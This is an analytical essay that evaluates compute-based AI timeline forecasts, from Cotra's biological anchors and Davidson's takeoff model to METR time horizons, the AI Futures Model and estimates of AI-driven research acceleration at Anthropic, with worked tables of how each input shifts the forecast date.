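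Her 2022 update made this part less accurate. She raised her estimate of computing per dollar almost tenfold, which with the same $1 billion gives nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2025, about eight times too high.

Alexander says both forecasters came close on spending and chip prices. That is right for Cotra up to 2025. But she expected spending to grow only 1.3-fold a year after that, and Epoch AI's figures so far show no sign of such a sharp slowdown.

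The main error in Ajeya Cotra's forecast was its rate of algorithmic progress. She assumed 1.3-fold growth a year, but the actual rate was threefold. Over five years, the first compounds to less than fourfold and the second to about 240-fold, so her estimate of effective compute for 2025 was about 65 times too low. Astral Codex Ten quotes her as saying she had spent "the least time thinking about algorithmic progress" of her four main inputs.

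She had started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured on image classification, then lengthened it. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model, which might need simultaneous advances in vision, language and movement. Alexander thinks the benchmark instead understated the pace of progress, because by 2020 matching AlexNet was an easy task with few savings left to find, and algorithms improve faster on hard tasks at the frontier. Faster estimates appeared soon afterwards. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* includes a 2022 estimate that computer vision algorithms were becoming 2.5 times as efficient each year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude.

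### How far each correction moves the date

The waiting-time formula gives a rough estimate of how far each error shifted the forecast date. The calculation below starts from Cotra's 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, multiplies it by five years of algorithmic progress, and finds when effective compute reaches 10³⁵ FLOP. It ignores her cap on spending, so the uncorrected date comes out slightly early. The corrected rates are Alexander's, 3.6-fold for physical compute and threefold for algorithms.

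| Inputs corrected | Effective compute in 2025 (FLOP) | Growth after 2025 | Year it reaches 10³⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.3-fold | 2047 |
| Spending and chips after 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.7-fold | 2037 |
| Algorithmic progress | 10²⁹ | 5.2-fold | 2033 |
| Both | 10²⁹ | 10.8-fold | 2031 |

Alexander's claim that fixing algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations therefore holds up. If Cotra had used the 16-month halving time without lengthening it, the forecast date would have been about 2041. Her adjustment made the forecast about six years later, and relying on image classification added another eight.

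The bottom row relies on a corrected record of the past, but it also assumes that physical compute will keep growing 3.6-fold a year until 2031, which requires budgets to keep growing too. If budget growth slows, algorithmic progress might also slow, because many of its gains may depend on scale.

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, and people who quote the result often don't distinguish between them. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved the date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering only the compute requirement, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, moved it to 2032. Making both changes moved it to late 2028. After allowing for slower growth in spending and for a range of scenarios, Crox settled on about 2030.

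Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when recalculated with Epoch AI's numbers. But those numbers account for less than six years of the change, and the rest depends on the lower requirement.

The evidence for that second change is much weaker. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Davidson had guessed that going from 1 percent to 100 percent would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so Crox placed full automation a little over five orders of magnitude above the 2024 systems. Crox inferred the 2.5 percent, which nobody had measured, from tests in which AI systems matched researchers who had about four hours for a task, and called the change debatable.

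The change also bases Crox's requirement on what existing AI can do instead of on biology. Davidson had taken his requirement from Cotra's distribution, which depends on the brain, the genome and evolution.

Some of Crox's scenarios are now old enough to check. In the aggressive scenario, AI fully automates all tasks by the end of 2026, which has not happened. The central scenario puts the cost of the leading data centres of 2027 at about $10 billion. That figure already looks low, because the hardware for xAI's Colossus had cost about $7 billion by March 2025 and such costs were doubling every year.

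### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that evolution and engineers search for designs so differently that the computing evolution used is no guide to what engineers will need. He also cited the writer Charles Platt's observation that people always put AI about thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 estimate was 2050, thirty years later. In a dialogue that Alexander's *Biological Anchors* discusses, Yudkowsky predicted that two years before the end of the world somebody would publish another biological estimate that put AGI thirty years away.

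It is an exaggeration to say that forecasters always put machine intelligence thirty years away. Moravec's dates ranged from ten to about forty years ahead, and the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected clustered at 15 to 25. Yudkowsky imagined Open Philanthropy answering that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to about 2050. Such stability would not show that the method is correct.

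Yudkowsky's better argument was that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra expected. If the current approach was going to take until the 2050s, many talented people would look for a faster one and probably find it before then. Either deep learning would pay off quickly or something would replace it. Astral Codex Ten concedes that he was basically right about timing, although the new paradigm has not appeared.

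Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made, because her estimate of when the computing would be affordable did not commit her to a particular path to AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. The method works better for the late limit than the early one. Cotra's reasons for expecting transformative AI this century look stronger than in 2020, but she gave it only a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, and many forecasters now put that chance at about 50 percent.

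The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a more specific criticism, that an elaborate model can depend on one or two inputs. He thought the crucial input was the continuation of Moore's law, since enough growth in computing will eventually meet any requirement, even a rerun of evolution. He also mentioned briefly that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. His general point was correct, but he picked the wrong input. The price of computing has behaved much as Cotra expected, while checking the algorithmic forecast would have revealed the largest error in the report.

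Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, guessed correctly in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought her forecast was overconfident because it used fixed numbers for core quantities instead of distributions that change over time. Alexander suggests that such distributions would have shown that algorithmic progress was a crucial input.

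Davidson's model is a partial test of this. He ran 10,000 simulations with varying growth rates and other inputs, and still found only a 10 percent chance of full automation before about 2030. Varying the inputs helps only if their ranges are wide enough to include the true values, and Davidson sampled between his own conservative and aggressive values, which were centred on the same slow algorithmic progress.

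In April 2020, while Cotra was still drafting, the economist David Roodman raised a different statistical problem. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, his main criticism was of her "ecumenical" way of combining the anchors. Cotra treated them as rival hypotheses and took a weighted mixture, which leaves the probability spread from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹. If they are instead noisy measurements of one quantity, the usual method gives more weight to the precise ones and produces a single, narrower peak between them. Cotra's choice seems right, because a human lifetime and the whole of evolution are not two measurements of the same thing, but the quality of a mixture still depends on which hypotheses it includes.

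One reply to Alexander in 2026 used this to attack the anchors themselves. In a back-of-the-envelope estimate with five inputs, each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. That doesn't hold if any input has no connection with reality. The critic's example was the evolution anchor, in which nearly all the computing happens inside roundworms. Alexander had argued that the extreme anchors hardly mattered because the highest and lowest cancelled out. The critic answered that a process that could produce such a number gave no reason to trust the numbers in the middle.

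The same critic thought Alexander was too quick to say that no new paradigm had appeared. Reasoning models produced much of the progress after 2024 without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Alexander calls this a kink in the trend and doubts that it made much difference over twelve orders of magnitude. Either way, this progress is hard to fit into Cotra's framework, because her formula has no term for computing used after training.

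### Would a correct date vindicate the anchors?

Alexander is unsure whether the anchors would deserve credit or would just have been lucky if transformative AI arrived in about 2031, as the corrected inputs suggest. The next table shows when effective compute reaches each level at Cotra's rates and at the observed rates, with the same starting points as before.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Anchor | Year at Cotra's rates | Year at observed rates |
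|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | Human lifetime | 2025 | 2023 |
| 10³¹ | Short horizon | 2036 | 2027 |
| 10³⁵ | Cotra's overall median | 2047 | 2031 |
| 10³⁸ | Long horizon | 2056 | 2034 |
| 10⁴¹ | Evolution | 2064 | 2037 |

At the observed rates, the anchors from the short horizon to evolution span ten orders of magnitude in required computing, but the dates they imply are only ten years apart. Someone who had picked a requirement in that range at random would also have named a date between 2027 and 2037. A correct date would support Cotra's decision to treat computing as the main driver of progress, and her forecast of how much companies would spend on it. It would be very weak evidence that she had used the brain to estimate the requirement correctly.

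Different errors can also lead to the same date. When Davidson reran his simulation in 2023 with a median requirement of about 10³¹ and kept the slow growth rates, the median date was 2034. Crox got the same year from fast growth and a requirement of 10³⁶, which is about 100,000 times larger.

A commenter on Alexander's review suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, so that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. There is no direct evidence for this, and she was unusually open about which numbers were guesses, but several of them depended heavily on her judgement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to lengthen the algorithmic halving time, and she chose the thousandfold multiplier on the lifetime anchor "somewhat arbitrarily".

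What AI could do as it passed each anchor's level of compute provides a limited test of the anchors. The lifetime anchor has probably failed, since effective compute passed 10²⁷ in about 2023 and economic growth is still far below 30 percent a year. Cotra had given this anchor a weight of only 5 percent, so its failure counts slightly in her favour.

Cotra's H is the time a model has to run in training before it gets feedback, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Alexander confuses the two when he argues that the short-horizon anchor has also failed because AI can already do tasks that take people hours without having transformed the economy. Developers still train language models largely by having them predict the next token, which is about the shortest horizon possible, and add reinforcement learning on longer problems. That such models can work for hours suggests that skills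 learned over short horizons carry over to long tasks. Cotra had mentioned this possibility, and it favours a lower compute requirement than her median.

On these rough figures, the largest training runs will reach the short-horizon level of 10³¹ in about 2027. If transformative AI arrived then, Cotra's median estimate of the compute required would have been 10,000 times too high, but her date, recalculated with corrected growth rates, would have been only four years late.

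## Compute-based AI forecasts in use in 2025 and 2026

The best-known current forecasts still project the growth of effective compute, but they no longer use the brain to estimate how much is needed. Forecasters instead measure what existing AI systems can do, estimate how quickly they are improving, and choose the level of ability whose arrival they want to predict. Crox had already changed Davidson's model in this way, by placing full automation a certain distance above the systems of 2024.

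Cotra estimated when AI could raise economic growth to 30 percent a year, while the newer models first estimate when AI will take over AI research.

### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The simplest current forecasts extend a line through past scores. The most popular score is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time (or, in a stricter version, 80 percent of the time). From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. In early 2026 METR added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones, and the recent trend came out much steeper. *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about tenfold a year, against threefold before 2024.

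The measurement gets less precise as models improve, because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and better models fail fewer tasks. Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a growth rate of tenfold a year, that range covers more than a year of progress.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids some of this by combining scores on many tests, but its points have no natural meaning. Epoch AI fitted several curves to the history of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models.

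Both trend lines depend on compute, though neither includes it as a variable. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that compute growth probably drove the rise in time horizons. Anyone who extends either line to 2030 therefore assumes that compute will keep growing at the old rate.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and a simulation, the AI Futures Model, at the end of that year. In the simulation, as in Davidson's model, AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The simulation's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

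The original version estimated the effective compute needed for this milestone from time horizons. The forecaster guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need, then extended the relation between horizon and effective compute until it reached that level. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required 80 percent horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The change and faster recent progress helped move Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

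By August the group no longer trusted horizons as the only guide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagreed about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially as log effective compute rises, and the answer can change the forecast enormously. The group added two alternatives, coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies) and revenue.

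The simplest form of the uplift method assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u₀ now, the milestone needs u*, and the gain doubles every d months, the wait is:

T = d × log₂((u* − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

This is the waiting-time formula with research speed-up in place of compute. Kokotajlo's median values were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which give a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. The table changes one input at a time, using other values that Lifland and colleagues mention.

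| Input changed | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 months |

The date depends mostly on how much AI helps programmers today, which nobody has measured well, and least on the requirement. The figure of 4 is an average from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may be too enthusiastic. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest believable value.

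METR's experiments show how hard it is to measure how much AI speeds up developers. In early 2025 it found that developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI. METR (2026) later reported some evidence of a speed-up. However, it had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. In July METR (2026) tried to infer the uplift at Anthropic from how much code its researchers produced, and one version of the calculation gave an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66. METR warned that AI code might be longer than human code for the same purpose, or barely worth writing.

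The revenue method assumes that the leading company's revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, then estimates how much the owner of an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on prices and on how much computing a company devotes to its customers. Its growth rate can also change just because one company overtakes another. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share rose.

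All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be more confident. The methods are less independent than they look, because he chose the inputs to all three. The group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views.

### Horizons on other kinds of work

A forecast based on time horizons also assumes that METR's tasks resemble the work that matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's set. Its author had expected a factor of four. The post also estimates that horizons on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies are a half to a third as long as on METR's set.

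*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much bigger shortfall. Naam used ECI scores to estimate METR horizons for recent models, then compared those estimates with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their internal work. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. By the same standard, the horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times too long.

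Naam's comparison depends on extrapolated horizons, which may explain part of his disagreement with Redwood. If he is right, the conversion error is a factor of about 30. Real work would then lag the trend line by 18 months at tenfold growth a year, or by nearly three years at the old pace. The lag stays fixed only if horizons on real work grow as fast as the trend line. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October, in which case the lag keeps growing.

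### The grading of *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, graded its numerical predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They calculated a pace for each prediction, where 100 percent means that events are on schedule and 50 percent means that they are moving half as fast. With each category of prediction weighted equally, progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75 percent, but seven of them concerned compute, so the lower figure is a better guide to AI ability. In August 2026, the group estimated the pace at 70 to 90 percent.

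Some of the scenario's written predictions were good. It expected the AI agents of 2025 to be impressive in theory but unreliable, and coding agents to work more like employees. But it expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the graders put the real lead at zero to two months. It also expected China to have merged its main AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

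Like Kurzweil, the authors graded their own forecasts, but they published their calculations and rated themselves much less favourably than he had rated himself. In August they judged that research speed-up was far behind schedule, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how large it was when the scenario began. They said their biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they used.

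### The number of very large models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is a purer compute forecast. It projected the size of the largest training run, assumed that other models would be spread below it much as in the past, and estimated how many would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. The first model known to do so was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The median projection was about 10 models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, the projection was about 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one.

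It is hard to tell how accurate the projection has been so far, because it covers notable models whose training compute can be estimated, and Epoch AI has little data on closed models released since early 2025. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which supports the lower end of the projection, but this evidence comes from only one company.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

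In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared outcomes with his own predictions and those of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
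| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
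| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it somewhat less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Todd blames two mistakes for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read test scores on a linear scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is the same step as going from 10 to 20, so a model with a very low score may be only a few steps from a good one.

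These misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because nearly all of them come from one unexpectedly fast trend. They also mostly concern tests and sales. Forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Still, the superforecasters of 2022 had made the same kind of error about AI benchmarks. In 2008, the people who erred had treated unusually fast supercomputer growth as normal, whereas this time they had discounted a recent acceleration. A forecaster could not have known from the trend line alone which case applied.

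### Chips, money and power

Computing power for AI is still growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s for AI by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million were running. The total had tripled in a year. Training compute for the largest language models had been growing by a factor of four to five each year, although the figures since early 2025 are poor.

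OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably more than a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta owned more chips than any of these but used many of them for advertising, recommendations and cloud customers. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects more than 10 in 2027. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year.

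Much of this growth has come from taking a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot continue for long. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 percent of the total and quadruple their computing every year while the total triples. Epoch AI calculates that their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry.

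To keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would then have to more than double its investment every year. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or around 7 percent of today's world output. Investors would pay for that only if AI had already begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Electricity supply is also a limit. In 2025, Epoch AI found that its first projections of training runs implied unreasonably high total electricity use in 2030, and it had to reduce the investment it had assumed.

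### What a slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what slower compute growth would do to time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, and good ideas get harder to find as they go. Under these assumptions, algorithmic progress settles at a fixed multiple of the growth in experimental compute. The forecast then reduces to a proportion:

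future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

All the rates are logarithmic. If compute growth halves, algorithmic progress halves with it, and so does the growth of the horizon.

They tested part of this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose developers trained models of different sizes with the same methods. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in nearly straight lines of similar slope that flattened somewhat at the top.

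They then used OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

The model's weak point is its assumption that only compute limits research. This rules out the possibility that AI systems will do so much of the research that algorithms improve faster with the same chips. If horizons start growing faster and compute does not, the model is incomplete.

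### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published evidence that this is happening. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

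The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by the old pace.

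*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause of the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

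Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace requires much more than doubling the speed of research. If training compute grows no faster than before, the whole acceleration in effective compute has to come from algorithms. At the recent rates of 3.6-fold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms, algorithms would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast as they do now. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

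Algorithmic research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments does not change, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of four to nine to make progress two to three times faster. Ideas also run out sooner when researchers go through them faster, so Cotra estimates that the labour speedup needed today is perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. This suggests that the threshold may already have been reached, but Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and METR's programming experiments have shown how unreliable such self-reports can be.

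Hardly any forecaster expected this. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold research speed-up due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of reaching that level by November was less than 4 percent. Research speed-up had been far behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but by their estimate it was now five months ahead.

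They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. This is an AI good enough that a company would replace its entire human research staff with it. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of these methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about itself, so their agreement is again weaker evidence than it seems.

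### An error budget for a forecast made today

The waiting-time formula shows how much each of these uncertainties matters. Crox's estimate of the compute needed for full automation was about 5.3 orders of magnitude above that of the best systems of late 2024. Two years of growth at 10.7-fold a year have covered about 2.1 of them, leaving 3.2. The table covers remaining gaps of two to four orders of magnitude and starts in December 2026.

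| Growth of effective compute | g (orders of magnitude a year) | Wait if the gap is 2 | Wait if the gap is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the recent rate | 2.06 | 1.0 year | 1.9 years |
| Recent rate | 1.03 | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| Half the recent rate | 0.51 | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Flat budgets | 0.32 | 6.2 years | 12.5 years |

The top row applies METR's doubling to effective compute, using the AI Futures Model's assumption that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. In the bottom row, spending stops growing, chips keep improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues would expect.

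For comparison, a forecaster in 1998 could have started from 100 MIPS for $1,000 and accepted Bostrom's range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for the brain. Moravec's historical growth rates ranged from one doubling every two years to one every year.

| | Forecast from 1998 | Forecast from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap (orders of magnitude) | 6 to 9 | 2 to 4 |
| Growth (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.32 to 2.06 |
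| Wait | 20 to 60 years | 1 to 12.5 years |
| Spread | 40 years | 11.5 years |
| Longest wait ÷ shortest | 3 | 13 |

The spread of forecast dates has fallen by more than two-thirds, mainly because growth is faster and the remaining gap is smaller. Relative to the length of the wait, however, today's forecast is about four times as uncertain. Most of this uncertainty comes from the growth rate. With a gap of three orders of magnitude, the range of growth rates moves the date by about eight years. At the recent growth rate, the range of gaps moves it by only two years, and doubling that range to four orders of magnitude would still move it by less than four.

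The ranges may also be too narrow. From 2006 to 2021, GPU price-performance grew by only 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, slower than the slowest rate the 1998 forecaster would have considered.

A slowdown that begins in 2030 matters less than the bottom row suggests. At the recent rate, effective compute would grow by a little over three orders of magnitude before then, enough to cover most of the range. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, flat budgets from 2030 would delay closing it from late 2030 to mid-2032.

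Compounding would have a larger effect. The formula divides the gap by a constant growth rate, g, but if AI keeps speeding up AI research, g rises as the gap closes. Suppose growth starts at twice the recent rate and doubles again with every two orders of magnitude gained. A gap of two orders of magnitude then closes in about eight months, a gap of four in about 13, and a gap of any size within 17. The size of the requirement hardly matters in such a forecast. The result depends mainly on whether the doubling continues, and the public evidence for it covers one company and one year.
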